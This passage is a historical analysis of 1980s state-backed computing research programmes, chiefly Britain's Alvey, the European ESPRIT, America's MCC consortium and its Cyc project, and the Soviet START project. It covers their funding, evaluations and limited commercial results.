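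Nobody had offered ministers another programme to compare with the plan, and neither they nor their officials could judge its technical choices. They argued about whether rival companies would cooperate, how much to pay them and how many staff to hire, but rarely about whether the plan backed the right chips. One critic of the plan told Keliher that the Treasury used a "Red Jelly Test" for such proposals, in which the case for a technology was weak if it still made sense after an official replaced the technology's name with "red jelly".

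The programme also looked cheap. When the government approved it on 28 April 1983, ministers told Parliament that the departments would pay the £200 million from their existing budgets, according to Hansard (1983), the official record of debates.

Ministers changed the committee's plan mainly by cutting the proposed subsidy for industry. The committee wanted the state to pay 90 percent of the cost of industrial projects whose results had to be widely shared, and 50 percent for the others. Thatcher insisted on 50 percent for all industrial projects, while universities still got 100 percent. The government argued that companies paying only a tenth of the cost would not be committed enough, and that the research might lose touch with what industry needed.

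Keliher thinks this decision did lasting damage. It shut out many small companies and reduced the power of Alvey's managers to tell the large ones what to work on.

Suppose a project costs £1 million. A company that expects to earn £1.2 million from it will go ahead without a grant. If the company expects £600,000, a 50 percent grant makes the project worthwhile, but if it expects £200,000, only the 90 percent grant does. A 50 percent rate therefore keeps research close to what companies already want, which is sensible if the aim is products but is a poor way to move an industry in a new direction. Yet Kenneth Baker, the minister for information technology, had told the Commons in February that an investment on this scale would determine the course of much of the industry's research (Hansard, 1983).

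### The directorate and the money

Brian Oakley, a former secretary of SERC, became director. When he and two colleagues moved into their office in June 1983, one of Keliher's sources recalled, "There was not even a paper clip." Thatcher had wanted a handful of staff, but Oakley persuaded each of the three public funders to provide about ten people, and nobody told her. The Department of Industry was to contribute £110 million, SERC £50 million and the Ministry of Defence £40 million.

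Each field had its own director. The defence ministry supplied the director for chips, and SERC the one for AI. The computer maker ICL and the electronics company Plessey lent the directors for software and interfaces. So people on loan from companies helped decide which companies got grants, sometimes including their own employers. Keliher does not allege any impropriety, and the full board of directors ruled on contentious cases. The programme also had a steering committee made up largely of industrialists, but one long-serving member told Keliher that it "decided nothing".

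A project normally had several partners, who had to share their results with each other and license them to other participants on reasonable terms. Negotiations over who would own the results sometimes lasted months. The first major contract, in April 1984, was for a £3.6 million software project involving four companies and the universities of York and Newcastle. Eventually 115 companies took part in 198 projects.

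Keliher's figures show how the division of the money changed, in millions of pounds from all sources:

| Field | Abingdon workshop, January 1982 | Alvey report, September 1982 | Allotted by June 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and chip-design software | 110 | 115 | 132 |
| Software engineering | 30 | 70 | 54 |
| Large demonstration projects | 30 | 58 | 43 |
| Human-computer interfaces | 5 | 44 | 48 |
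| Knowledge-based systems (AI) | 30 | 26 | 51 |
| Communications | 18 | 19 | 5 |
| Education, management and other | 27 | 20 | – |
| Total | 250 | 352 | 333 |

AI's position recovered somewhat once the programme was running, and it ended up with about 15 percent of the money, compared with 40 percent for chips. The demonstration projects were meant to show the new technologies in use. Early proposals included a voice-controlled word processor and a system to help people deal with complicated social security law.

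By Keliher's provisional estimates, GEC received £18.8 million, Plessey £15.6 million, ICL £11.9 million, British Telecom £10.3 million and the defence electronics company Ferranti £8.2 million. Together they received nearly half of the government money that went to industry.

The companies' own contributions are much less certain. Keliher assumed that the companies matched the government's payments to them, and notes that nobody could prove or disprove this. If a company relabelled research it was already doing as its half of a project, that research would still appear in the table as new spending.

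There is reason to suspect that some did, especially in chips. An official at the Department of Industry told Keliher that his division thought the major companies would have done this work anyway, with their own money or the defence ministry's. The ministry had been planning its own chip programme, which it merged into Alvey.

In the memoir that Ostler reviewed, Bill Fawcett, the director for chips, said that if Alvey was paying GEC and Plessey to do things they would not otherwise do, either Alvey or the companies had "got something wrong". But both could have been right, because some research is worth doing for the country but not for any one company, since rivals would copy the results. This is the usual argument for subsidies, and it would have been a good reason to pay for work the companies had turned down.

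### What the evaluations could measure

The National Audit Office's *The Alvey Programme for Advanced Information Technology* (1988) was a value-for-money review, in which Parliament's auditors examine how well a department has spent public money. It came out that March, three months before the programme's five years were up. By then auditors could check how officials had chosen, monitored and paid for projects, but they could say little about sales because some projects had started little more than a year earlier.

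The Department of Trade and Industry (DTI), which had absorbed the Department of Industry, and the research council also paid for an evaluation of the programme while it ran. Guy and Georghiou presented the evaluation's lessons to a United Nations seminar in a paper titled *Real-time evaluation and the management of mission-oriented research* (1989). The final report, *Evaluation of the Alvey programme for advanced information technology* (Guy, 1991), is more than 200 pages long.

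This design lets evaluators ask companies what they expect from a project before anyone knows how it will turn out, instead of relying on memories that the outcome may have influenced. Evaluators can also warn managers about problems in time to fix them. However, participants who hope for another grant have a reason to give positive answers.

Additionality would have been hard to measure by any method. A comparison like Branstetter and Sakakibara's needs similar companies outside the programme, but only five or six British companies had any serious ability in advanced chips, and the largest of them were in the programme.

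Keliher's interviews are good evidence about who had influence and what they wanted, but much weaker evidence about the value of the research. He also finished before the programme ended.

### Better contacts, few new products

The companies and universities liked working together. Only three of Keliher's interviewees criticised collaboration, and several prominent industrialists expected it to be the programme's main legacy. Ostler, who knew the participants well from working for the directorate that succeeded Alvey, agrees that most people see it this way. But he found no evidence that collaboration helped industry adopt new technology faster.

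The number of skilled people also grew. One industrialist estimated that 700 or 800 specialists were available for the programme at the start and about 2,000 some three years later. Alvey was not the only cause, since the government had announced a separate training scheme in December 1982. According to Hansard (1983), that scheme included 70 new university posts and 1,000 extra postgraduate places for 1983–84.

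Some of the research went well. One project, which included the universities of Cambridge and Liverpool, made a liquid crystal display that ran on a lower voltage than any before it. The programme did less well at providing computers and email for its researchers. Oakley bought them an untried GEC computer in bulk for purely patriotic reasons, and later called this "an expensive mistake". Only 600 of the nearly 2,000 participants ever registered for the programme's email service. The programme was funding research on making computers easier to use, but its network director gave the service's poor user interface as one reason for the low uptake.

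Alvey produced few commercial results. Ostler wrote in 1990 that Britain had less of an advanced chip industry than when the programme began, and that software engineers were no closer to methods that industry could adopt. He gave no figures, but Oakley also admitted that the programme had not yet led to many successful products.

However, less than three years into the programme, participants in about 40 percent of the chip and software projects reported good progress in exploiting their results. Keliher takes this as a sign that much of the work was never pre-competitive, because new technology normally takes several years to reach production. He cites a company that used its grant to improve a product for which it already held the worldwide licence. His explanation is plausible, and it would mean that the projects closest to the market least needed public money.

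Lord Flowers, a scientist, had warned the House of Lords in January 1984 that technology, rather than users' needs, was driving the research. He also complained that defence staff had too much say in the chip work and might misjudge commercial markets (Hansard, 1984). Much of what he feared happened. Keliher argues that, without clear objectives from the committee or the directorate, the large companies shaped the research to suit their safest customers, the armed forces and British Telecom. This helped them keep their existing business but prepared them poorly to compete with Japanese and American firms abroad.

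### Oakley's case that research is not enough

In *Look Back in Alvey*, Oakley argued that paying for research cannot build a high-technology industry unless companies also have good reasons to invest in turning the results into products. That stage needs capital, and high interest rates had for many years discouraged British companies from investing. He thought the government could do most through its economic and tax policies, and could also help by providing good communications, education and training.

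The argument is convenient for the man who ran the programme, since it puts much of the blame on the Treasury. It also fits the evidence fairly well, because Alvey did better at producing research than at getting companies to use it. Interest rates matter a great deal for long projects. If a product will bring in £10 million in five years, a company that has to earn 15 percent a year on its money can justify spending about £5 million on it today. At 5 percent, it could spend nearly £8 million.

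But interest rates can't explain why the programme had so few users, or why the chip makers kept to defence. Ostler puts more weight on the companies' managers. He thinks they needed help deciding which technologies would be profitable and how to acquire them, whether through in-house research or by other means. He also cites the government's chief scientific adviser, John Fairclough, who pointed out that Alvey's money went to a sector that already got most of its research funding from the state. More state funding was unlikely to make the sector less dependent on it. Oakley and Ostler could both be right, since cheaper capital would not have helped a company that had no plan for using its research.

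### The plan of 1986 and the end of the programme

The participants expected a second programme. In October 1985 a minister said any decision would have to take account of proposals for European collaboration (Hansard (1985)). Early the next year Sir Austin Bide, of the drug company Glaxo, took charge of a committee to plan what should come next. Unlike Alvey's committee, this one included companies that used computers, such as Barclays Bank and the supermarket chain Sainsbury's.

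In November 1986, Bide's committee proposed spending more than £1 billion over five years, including £425 million from the government. About half would go to research and half to applications. Funding applications was a sensible response to the complaints about Alvey, because users and suppliers would develop systems together. Suggested projects included safe software for railway signals and electronic payment in shops. But this would also put public money into work much closer to the market, and ministers had been uneasy even about supporting basic research.

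The government took more than a year to reject a proposed follow-up to Alvey. In April 1988 a minister confirmed that there would be only a smaller programme of about £84 million over five years. Two days earlier, ministers had reached final agreement on the second phase of ESPRIT. According to Hansard (1988), the Labour MP Jeremy Bray objected that relying on ESPRIT left a "void" in support for British companies trying to apply what they learned from their European partners.

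Ostler's figures suggest that the government cut funding for collaboration within Britain by about half, though he writes that it cut off 90 percent. Alvey had £200 million of public money over five years, or £40 million a year, and the new programme had just under £60 million over three, or almost £20 million a year. Even so, companies showed little interest in the new grants, which came with stricter rules.

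Sources give different dates for the programme because it wound down gradually. It began in 1983, counting from the government's approval and the opening of Oakley's office, or in 1984, counting from the first major contract. By February 1987 the directorate had committed all its money, and Oakley retired that October, which is probably why Ostler puts the close in 1987. The official five years ended in June 1988. Stansell's *U.K. Panel Seeks $1.5 Billion to Extend Alvey Computer Project* gives 1989, and other accounts give 1990, presumably because the last projects were still running.

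Timothy Walker, who had worked under Oakley and ran the successor programme, defended the decision to stop. He argued that if Alvey had helped to break down the barriers to collaboration, the job was done, and if it hadn't, there was no point in trying again. His argument holds only if collaboration was the goal. In 1983 ministers had told Parliament that the central purpose was to prepare the way for products that Britain could sell in competition with the rest of the world, and by that standard the job was not done.

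## Research shared between firms: Europe's ESPRIT and America's MCC

As Alvey wound down, British ministers relied more on ESPRIT, the European Community's programme for joint research in information technology. ESPRIT paid half the cost of projects that companies in different member states carried out together. American firms planned the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) in 1982. It ran a shared laboratory in Austin, Texas, funded mostly with private money. Neither ESPRIT nor MCC set out to build one particular machine. ESPRIT helped European companies form alliances and agree on technical standards, but Europe's chip and computer makers remained weak. MCC's members left much of its research unused and gradually stopped paying for it.

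### How twelve companies designed ESPRIT

The European Commission had tried to start a computing programme in the 1970s, but Germany and France attacked it as competition for their own. Étienne Davignon, the commissioner for industry, therefore went to the companies those governments were protecting. He brought together the heads of the twelve largest, including Siemens, Philips, Olivetti, Bull, GEC and ICL. *Business Forums and Industrial Policy* (Salén and Ballor, 2026) shows from Davignon's papers that the president of IBM Europe suggested this format, which he knew from the American Business Roundtable. The Commission then left IBM out because all twelve companies opposed IBM's dominance.

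*High-Tech Europe* (Sandholtz, 1992) gives the fullest account of what followed, drawing on interviews with many of the executives and officials. Davignon told the companies that if they wanted to cooperate, he would find the money. Their engineers wrote most of the technical plan. At one planning meeting, each company took a room, and executives went from room to room in pairs looking for projects they could share. The companies then lobbied their governments and presented the plan as their own, because it would have had no credibility as a product of Commission studies.

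This method got the plan approved, but it also helped the twelve companies get much of the money. They received about 70 percent of the funds in the pilot phase of 1983 and half in the first main phase, when companies with fewer than 500 employees received 14 percent. ICL's managing director, Robb Wilmot, told Commission officials in 1982 that he suspected about half the group just wanted the funding and didn't really intend to cooperate.

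ESPRIT's research had to be pre-competitive, partly for legal reasons. The Community's founding treaty gave the Commission no power to run an industrial policy, so it could not openly help particular firms in the market. The legislation defined pre-competitive work as research five to ten years away from commercial use, but a Commission official gave Sandholtz a more practical definition, "Anything two companies are willing to do together."

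### What ESPRIT spent, and who got it

The Community's research ministers approved the first main phase on 28 February 1984. It had a budget of 1.5 billion ECU, the Community's unit of account, which the euro later replaced at one to one. The Community and the participants each paid half. The money was supposed to last five years but ran out in three. A second phase of about 3.2 billion ECU, split the same way, got final approval in April 1988.

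Together the two phases came to more than $5 billion, about five times the cost of Strategic Computing. But ESPRIT divided this among hundreds of projects, and half of it was the participants' own money. The planners expected to divide the work of the first phase as follows:

| Field | Person-years over five years | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced information processing, including AI | 1,695 | 24% |
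| Microelectronics | 1,670 | 23% |
| Office automation | 1,450 | 20% |
| Software | 1,440 | 20% |
| Computer-integrated manufacturing | 944 | 13% |

Member states wanted *juste retour*, or fair return, with each country's companies and universities winning contracts worth roughly what the country paid in. Belgium and other small states had no giant electronics firms, so they asked for protection and got a guarantee that a quarter of the budget would be reserved for smaller projects. France wanted to limit the money to genuinely European companies and settled for vaguer wording. Germany and Britain held up approval until the Commission promised to fund ESPRIT's first two years from existing research budgets.

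Once the programme was running, it had no formula for national shares, and the Commission published no figures on them. Outside experts first judged proposals without knowing who had written them. But a committee of government representatives had to approve the final list, and its members sometimes bargained to add a partner or merge two projects. British organisations took part in 158 of the 226 projects in the first phase, French ones in 157 and German ones in 133. Greece and Spain had 22 each, and Luxembourg had one.

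One committee member told Sandholtz that *juste retour* had caused no problems. *The Bureaucratic Imperative* (Ringrose 1994) describes British policy in 1984 and 1985 as "getting juste retour", and argues that civil servants' competition for budgets and responsibilities affected policy when ministers gave no consistent direction. Both accounts could be right, because there were so many projects that most countries could get an acceptable share without a public fight. But the bargaining led to merged projects, which participants complained caused serious problems. Reviewers later put the practical limit at about six partners per project, while the largest project had twenty.

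The most damaging dispute was over money for other programmes. The Commission had put the second phase of ESPRIT into the Framework Programme, its overall plan for Community research, hoping that ESPRIT's popularity would help less popular projects through. France, Germany and Britain supported ESPRIT but resisted the Framework Programme's total of 10.3 billion ECU. The governments took until September 1987 to agree on 5.2 billion, and Britain insisted on holding back a further 417 million. Meanwhile, the companies warned that they would have to release or reassign 600 researchers.

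### What the reviews of ESPRIT measured

The Commission appointed a board of outside experts to review the first phase at its midpoint. Two members were not complete outsiders, since the chairman had worked for Philips and another member had worked for the French company Thomson and advised the Commission. The board sent a questionnaire to 477 participants, and half replied. Of those who replied, 97 percent rated the collaboration good or very good.

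The board also asked whether participants would have done the work without ESPRIT. Seventy percent said they would have done it at a reduced level, and 24 percent said they would not have done it at all. This is useful evidence that ESPRIT led to extra research, and better than anything available for Alvey, although it too comes from people who might have wanted another grant. The answers don't show how much smaller the projects would have been. About 85 percent said ESPRIT had made their aims more ambitious. It sped up research for 30 percent of them and slowed it down for 33 percent.

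By the end of 1988, according to the programme's annual report, 130 of the 226 projects had produced 166 "major results". Forty-two of these results had contributed to products or services already on sale, and thirty to international standards. In the final review of the first phase, 47 percent of participants reported new products as a benefit, and 70 percent reported better know-how. These are respectable numbers for research that was supposed to be years from the market, but they don't measure how well the products sold or how much ESPRIT contributed to each one.

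ESPRIT's clearest practical achievement was in standards, which let machines from different makers work together. One project developed what became the European and international standard for office documents. The twelve companies also set up a separate group to promote Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a set of rules for connecting computers, so that customers would not have to keep buying from IBM. In 1984 the British government announced that it would require OSI in the computers it bought, and IBM said it would develop products that used it. The internet's protocols later displaced OSI, so the campaign's success did not give European firms a lasting advantage.

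Companies also formed more partnerships within Europe. Jean-Marie Cadiou, who ran ESPRIT at the Commission, counted 6 alliances between European firms in 1983 and 46 in 1986. Alliances between European and American firms rose from 32 to 49. Bull, ICL and Siemens opened a joint research centre near Munich, where fifty researchers worked on expert systems and related subjects. Executives at Bull and Siemens credited the contacts they had made through ESPRIT. Some of this growth would probably have happened anyway, because rising research costs were pushing companies everywhere into alliances. But American partners could also share those costs, and alliances with them grew much more slowly.

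ESPRIT did much worse against its original economic goal. Salén and Ballor report that it was supposed to help European firms win about 30 percent of the world market within a decade, in line with Europe's share of demand. The Community's Court of Auditors later concluded that ESPRIT had failed to make European electronics competitive. According to Tech Monitor, the auditors found that Europe accounted for 34 percent of world demand for integrated circuits but only 9 percent of supply. They also wrote that many projects had been run with little attention to whether anyone would buy the results.

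The 9 percent share was far from the goal, and it isn't clear whether it was a rise or a fall. In the early 1980s the Commission put Europe's share of chip production at 13 percent, but European-owned companies made about half of that in the United States. The share had fallen if the auditors counted those American factories, but had risen from about 6.5 percent if they left them out.

ESPRIT was probably too small to reach its market-share target. The Commission estimated that the first phase would equal about 6 percent of the Community industry's spending on research and development in information technology. ESPRIT's defenders could reasonably reply that the target was unrealistic and that the program should be judged on cooperation. A research director at GEC told Sandholtz that there was "almost more benefit from the companies knowing each other better" than from the technical results.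 But the Commission had warned governments about Japanese and American competition when it asked them for the money, so the auditors were right to check whether Europe had become more competitive.

### MCC and the antitrust law of 1984

William Norris, chairman of the computer maker Control Data, had the idea for MCC. He used the Fifth Generation project to persuade other companies that they had to share research. According to Texas Monthly's *Is MCC Obsolete*, ten firms joined at first, including Motorola, Digital Equipment and Advanced Micro Devices. Each paid $500,000 for a share in the corporation and then subscribed to the research projects it wanted. Multinational Monitor (1984) reported a planned budget of $50 million to $100 million a year.

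Rival firms that plan research together in the United States take a legal risk, because a company harmed by an illegal agreement between competitors can normally sue for three times its losses. Congress reduced this risk in the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984. A consortium could notify the government of its membership and, in specified circumstances, limit plaintiffs to their actual losses, as a later MCC notice in the Federal Register shows.

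The National Academies' *The Government Role in Civilian Technology* (1992) dates MCC's founding to 1982, two years before the Act, so the Act can't have brought the members together, though the same report calls MCC one of the first ventures formed under it. The Act made MCC safer to continue and later consortia easier to start. The European Commission adopted a similar exemption for joint research in late 1984.

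MCC was also less private than it looked. Cities competed to host it, and Austin won with help from the state's politicians, banks and companies. The University of Texas agreed to provide land and, with private contractors, a $22 million building that MCC would rent for $1 a year.

### Cyc and the rest of MCC's research

MCC's most ambitious AI project was Cyc, which Doug Lenat came from Stanford in 1984 to lead. It was an attempt to write down common-sense knowledge, which McCarthy had found nobody working on at ICOT. For example, in the sentence "Anna poured water from the jug into the glass until it was full," "it" means the glass. To work that out, a computer has to know that pouring empties one container and fills the other, which a person wouldn't think to mention.

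Lenat's team tried to collect millions of such facts. They kept diaries of everyday activities, visited shops, looked through the Yellow Pages for the names of ordinary objects and interviewed small children. In the end they relied mostly on thinking about what they already knew. After ten years, Lenat told Texas Monthly that Cyc would be able to read children's books and encyclopedias in about a year. The magazine wrote that Cyc might be "an utter waste of time" or change the world.

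Language models trained on huge amounts of text eventually learned to handle sentences like the one about Anna. Lenat had chosen an important problem, but the field largely moved on from his method. Cyc is still a good argument for MCC, because hardly any company would have paid for such risky research for ten years on its own.

MCC had more success with hardware, especially in connecting chips and packing several together. Its work on chip-design software went badly. From 1985 to 1988 it wrote 70 percent of this software in LISP, which none of its members adopted. Meanwhile, other companies started selling design software that made MCC's unnecessary.

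### Why the members left

MCC appealed to companies because they could share the cost of research. If ten companies each put $1 million into a project, each would get access to $10 million of research. But a member benefited only if it could use enough of the results. One that could use only a twentieth would have paid $1 million for about $500,000 worth of research. Werner, who had been responsible for getting MCC's design software to its members, wrote in *He Built It, But They Didn't Come* (1994) that many members did not think they were even recovering their investment.

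The founders had expected members to lend MCC researchers, who would later take the results back to their companies. The companies would not lend their best people, so Bobby Inman, MCC's first head, hired about 90 percent of his researchers from outside. Members received written reports, which often went unread. When a company did send someone to Austin, it often sent one of its own researchers, who might see MCC as a rival for the same budget. One employee of a member company in Dallas couldn't get the money for a two-day trip to Austin.

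MCC members Lockheed, Unisys and Allied-Signal decided to leave at the end of 1987 (Los Angeles Times, *Lockheed said it is leaving a high-tech consortium*, 1987). MCC's later heads shortened its projects, looked for government contracts and let researchers start their own companies. One sold software for moving data between databases and made $3.5 million in its first full year. None of the members that had paid for the research wanted to bring it to market.

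By 1994, private support for MCC had fallen to less than half its peak of over $60 million a year, according to Werner. MCC had also formed a joint enterprise with a small chip company that turned out to be using a competitor's secrets, and a jury awarded the competitor more than $26 million. MCC settled and attracted new members in 1999, but its board voted to close it in 2000.

MCC's defenders point to its wider influence. The IC² Institute's *R&D Collaboration on Trial* notes that more than 200 American consortia followed, and many people in Austin credit MCC with starting the city's technology boom. Both claims are plausible, though the institute belongs to the University of Texas, which had helped to recruit MCC. Neither effect would have done much for a company like Honeywell, whose vice president complained of spending more than $16 million and getting nothing for it.

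### Why joint research seldom changed products

In both ESPRIT and MCC, keeping research pre-competitive made cooperation possible but also kept the research away from the work each company cared about most. The final review of ESPRIT's first phase criticized the early plans for not covering technologies that mattered to the large firms' main businesses. MCC's members were reluctant to describe their technical problems in detail because their competitors might hear about them.

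Somebody also has to pay to turn a result into a product. At MCC, this required a manager inside a member company to argue for an idea from outside, and few did. MCC's distance from its members made this harder, but it can't be the whole explanation, because ESPRIT's companies did the research in their own laboratories and still had trouble exploiting it.

Standards were an exception because a shared standard is only useful if competitors adopt it too. The American chip consortium SEMATECH, founded in 1987 with federal money, also worked on something its members all needed, which was better manufacturing equipment. In 1991 about two-thirds of its professional and technical staff were on loan from members, which made it easier for them to take results back to their companies. Loaning staff is not enough on its own, though, since ICOT's engineers also returned to their companies, which still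 had little use for its machines.

### Why ESPRIT outlasted MCC

Each MCC member could decide for itself whether the research was worth the money. When the market for large computers collapsed, many had to cut costs, and it was easier to cut MCC than to lay off their own staff. ESPRIT gave companies a reason to stay, because its grants paid for half of the work in their own laboratories.

ESPRIT also had political support that did not depend on its results. The programme gave the Commission a role in research policy and had participants in every member state. Around 1992 an independent board with members from Fiat, IBM and Daimler-Benz recommended replacing ESPRIT with new research efforts, according to CORDIS's *Commission reply to criticism of ESPRIT, RACE and DRIVE*. The Commission replied that it had already taken many of the board's recommendations into account. In 1994 another advisory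 group, which included six representatives of the original twelve companies, told governments to rely on markets rather than spend more public money. Yet the Framework Programme's budget almost doubled, from 5.7 billion ECU for 1990–1994 to 11.1 billion for 1994–1998.

ESPRIT ended in 1998, but Community funding for joint research continued under other names. Its successor, Horizon Europe, has a budget of 94 billion euros for 2021–2027. Salén and Ballor see this continued funding as ESPRIT's main legacy, and anyone who thinks Europe needs a common research policy can count it as a success. That the funding continued is much weaker evidence that the research was worth the money. CORDIS's *Auditors question Commission's evaluation of research funding programmes* reports that when the auditors later examined three of the Framework Programmes, they found no studies of their longer-term results.

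## The Soviet START project

START was a temporary team of 200 to 300 Soviet researchers who built experimental computers and AI software between April 1985 and April 1988. They finished their prototypes by the deadline, but none of the machines went into mass production, even though the Soviet state owned the laboratories, the factories and almost every organisation that might want a computer. State ownership should have made START's research easier to put to use than that of ESPRIT and MCC, which depended on private companies to adopt their work.

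*Soviet Advanced Technology* (Wolcott, 1993), an American doctoral dissertation that draws on interviews with the engineers, is the fullest outside account of START. Participants wrote *Project START*, an article in a 1991 special issue of the magazine *Communications of the ACM*. Marchuk, START's deputy leader, looks back on the work with open affection in *The START Project* (2011), published in a volume on Soviet computing from IFIP, an international federation of computing societies. Krayneva (2023) wrote a later history, published on the website of the institute that grew out of START.

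### How Japan's plan helped the proposal

In early 1983, three AI researchers, Alexander Narinyani, Viktor Bryabrin and Enn Tyugu, began discussing a Soviet counterpart to the Fifth Generation project. They soon brought in Vadim Kotov, a specialist in parallel computing at the Academy of Sciences' Computing Center in Novosibirsk. Kotov had close ties to Guriy Marchuk, who chaired the State Committee for Science and Technology and was the father of Alexander Marchuk, the deputy leader. In 1978, three years before the Tokyo conference, Kotov and Guriy Marchuk had published a plan for a parallel computer called MARS. Kotov saw the new project as a chance to get more support for MARS.

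Academy researchers also resented that Soviet industry had concentrated since the late 1960s on copying American computers, especially IBM's. Copying saved a great deal of research and gave Soviet users access to IBM's software, but it meant that Soviet machines always came after the originals. Alexander Marchuk thinks the policy entrenched the country's lag. He writes that the state committee asked a group under Kotov to assess how serious a threat Japan's project was and to propose a direction for Soviet computing. The group worked in isolation for a month and wrote a report that "said very little of the Japanese project".

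The founders emphasized Japan much more when they needed approval. According to Wolcott, they found it very useful to present START as the Soviet answer to the Fifth Generation project. This made their goals look sound to officials, who also wanted to show that the country was competing in advanced computing. But the comparison added almost nothing to the technical requirements. Like Laurence Clarke in Britain, Kotov and his colleagues already had research they wanted to continue, and they used the Japanese project to argue for it.

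### A temporary team in a planned economy

Institutes of the Academy of Sciences did most of the basic research, and their researchers usually belonged to one laboratory permanently. Industrial ministries had their own institutes and factories, so anyone who wanted to turn an Academy design into a machine needed help from ministries that had little reason to give it.

In August 1983 the government authorised "temporary scientific-technical collectives", which could bring together people from several organisations for a fixed period. START's founders chose this form. Krayneva describes it as a new way of organising science under perestroika, Mikhail Gorbachev's reform programme, but its legal basis dates from before he took office.

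The founders kept START small. An earlier national programme for computerised management had disappointed, the economy was weakening, and Soviet industry could not make the parts for a leading supercomputer. A large project would also have needed military money, which meant more bureaucracy and less freedom. Guriy Marchuk wanted a larger project and invited industrial institutes and defence officials to help plan it. The proposal gained an industrial part, which existed officially but came to nothing. The founders went ahead with the research part and turned away other groups that wanted to join.

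The founders ended up with Academy groups in Novosibirsk, Moscow and Tallinn, plus one industrial laboratory in Novosibirsk. Even this arrangement needed 121 signatures, including those of officials responsible for justice, wages and trade unions. If one body objected to something, the founders had to get all the others to approve the resulting change. The three-year project took almost two years to approve, from the first formal drafts in the summer of 1983 to the start of work on 1 April 1985.

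START received about 5 million rubles a year. Wages give a better idea than exchange rates of what that could buy in a Soviet laboratory. The researchers were to get an average bonus of 3,000 rubles if they met their goals, roughly ten months' pay. At that rate, START's annual budget equalled the wages of about 1,400 people, several times the size of the team, which left plenty for equipment and factory work.

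The founders originally wanted to combine all their research in one MARS computer. Wolcott found that START was in practice a collection of separate projects. The groups met for one long conference each January near Moscow and otherwise worked mostly apart. They couldn't agree on an operating system, so they supported two.

### The prototypes

MARS-M was a machine for scientific calculation. One group of processors located data in memory and fetched them, while another did the arithmetic. The two groups exchanged data through queues, and an operation could start as soon as its numbers arrived. When adding two long lists, for example, the machine could fetch the second pair of numbers while still adding the first. *Concurrency + Modularity + Programmability = MARS* (1991), from the same special issue as *Project START*, has the main design principles in its title.

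The state committee demanded 50 million arithmetic operations a second. Kotov thought 10 million was more realistic, and they settled on 20 million. The prototype had one unit for addition and one for multiplication, each able to produce one result per clock cycle. With the planned cycle of 88 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), its peak would have been about 22.7 million operations a second. But the engineers had to lengthen the cycle in three steps to 108 nanoseconds, which lowered the peak to 18.5 million. The Connection Machine that DARPA was giving to its researchers at the time could sustain more than a hundred times as many.

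Alexander Marchuk complains that Gorbachev told a meeting of young Communists that Kotov's team had created a supercomputer capable of 100 million operations a second. Nobody had set START such a target. The number is less absurd if it includes every kind of instruction, since MARS-M's theoretical peak by that count was about 240 million a second, but most of those instructions only moved data or controlled the program.

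START's largest project began in 1983, when a few undergraduates at Novosibirsk State University told Alexander Marchuk that they knew how to build a 32-bit computer, one that handles 32 binary digits at a time. According to Wolcott, no other 32-bit processor was available in the Soviet Union. The students' design, Kronos, borrowed heavily from the Lilith, a Swiss computer built around the programming language Modula-2, but used standard Soviet chips. START's engineers linked four Kronos processors into a parallel machine called MARS-T, and the Tallinn group built a workstation around the same processor.

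A state commission accepted the results in 1988. START's other deputy director, Yevgeny Kuznetsov, said the team had done at least five years' work in three. That is doubtful for MARS-M, because its engineers had started designing it in 1980. The software was also less complete than the insiders suggest. Alexander Marchuk lists C++ and Fortran compilers (programs that translate those languages into machine instructions) among the results. But Wolcott reports that MARS-M never got a Fortran compiler, and that nobody finished the C compiler that the Moscow and Tallinn groups needed to run their programs on Kronos.

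### Two factories and no customers

START paid a chip factory in Kiev, Kristall, to put the core of the Kronos processor on a single chip with about 30,000 transistors. Kristall was keen to have the work, and may have had spare capacity because it had already failed to copy an Intel processor. It received 1 to 1.5 million rubles a year during START, or 20 to 30 percent of the project's budget. After about four years it produced a chip with too many errors to be usable. Some people suspected that the factory was in no hurry because the payments would stop once the chip worked, but Wolcott thinks the main problem was technical.

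The factory in Penza that built MARS-M was capable of the work but had more orders than it could fill. A deputy minister signed the order for MARS-M in 1982, and little happened for three years. In 1985 Guriy Marchuk called local Communist Party leaders, who reprimanded the factory's director. The offended director stopped work on MARS-M. Work resumed at the end of the year, after Marchuk persuaded the minister for the radio industry to issue an order. Researchers still had to travel from Novosibirsk to Penza every month for nearly three years to keep the work going, and they sometimes waited months for chips.

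The chairman of the state committee could fund research, but he had no direct authority over these factories, which belonged to other ministries. To some extent, then, START may show the weakness of a divided government rather than of central control. Wolcott estimates that Penza could have built MARS-M in a year if it had been the top priority, and the Soviet state did find computers for its most important military projects. But putting one project first means taking scarce parts from another, and even top priority would not have enabled Kristall to make a working Kronos chip.

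The state's order for MARS-M also did not guarantee that anyone would use it. The machine relied on an Elbrus, a large Soviet computer, to read and store data, and there were probably no more than fifty Elbrus installations in the country. A chemistry institute in Novosibirsk wanted to simulate reactions on MARS-M, but its programs were in Fortran, and it lost interest when the designers could not supply a compiler in time. The designers had answered to the Academy and the state committee, which wanted original research and a certain peak speed, and nobody who needed a computer for daily work had set the requirements.

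Alexander Marchuk blames the "economical and political collapse of the late eighties" for industry's failure to use START's results. The collapse did end the work, but the Penza delays began in 1982, the trouble with Fortran came from early design decisions, and research funding rose in 1989. The reforms even helped by making the Penza factory want to mass-produce MARS-M, since it now had fewer state orders and could keep its profits. However, the factory expected the researchers to find the chips, and funding for the machine ran out in 1990.

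Kronos had one more chance in 1990, when Kotov's new institute and a company he had helped set up borrowed 5 million rubles to put Kronos workstations into production. They had tentative orders for 30 to 50 machines at 100,000 rubles each, so the sales would at best have covered the loans. They sold fewer than ten. By then, imported personal computers were better value.

Some of the software lasted longer. Tyugu told Alexander Marchuk that researchers were still using NUT, the Tallinn group's programming system, to model complex processes. Krayneva credits START with helping to create the Institute of Informatics Systems in Novosibirsk in 1990. Kotov and others had wanted such an institute since the late 1970s, so START probably only made it easier to get. Alexander Marchuk considers the researchers' professional growth more important than the machines. This is plausible, but many of the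 researchers left the country, and the new institute had lost about a quarter of its staff by mid-1991.

### The CIA's assessment

In March 1985, a month before START began, the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* concluded that the Soviet Union had "little prospect" of catching up with the United States. The report mainly compared the dates when American and Soviet customers first received civilian products that did the same job.

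| Technology | Estimated American lead |
|---|---|
| Internal memory | At least 3 years |
| Microprocessors | 4–6 years |
| 16-bit minicomputers | 4–6 years |
| IBM-type mainframes | 7–8 years |
| Supercomputers | At least 9 years |
| High-performance magnetic storage | More than 10 years |

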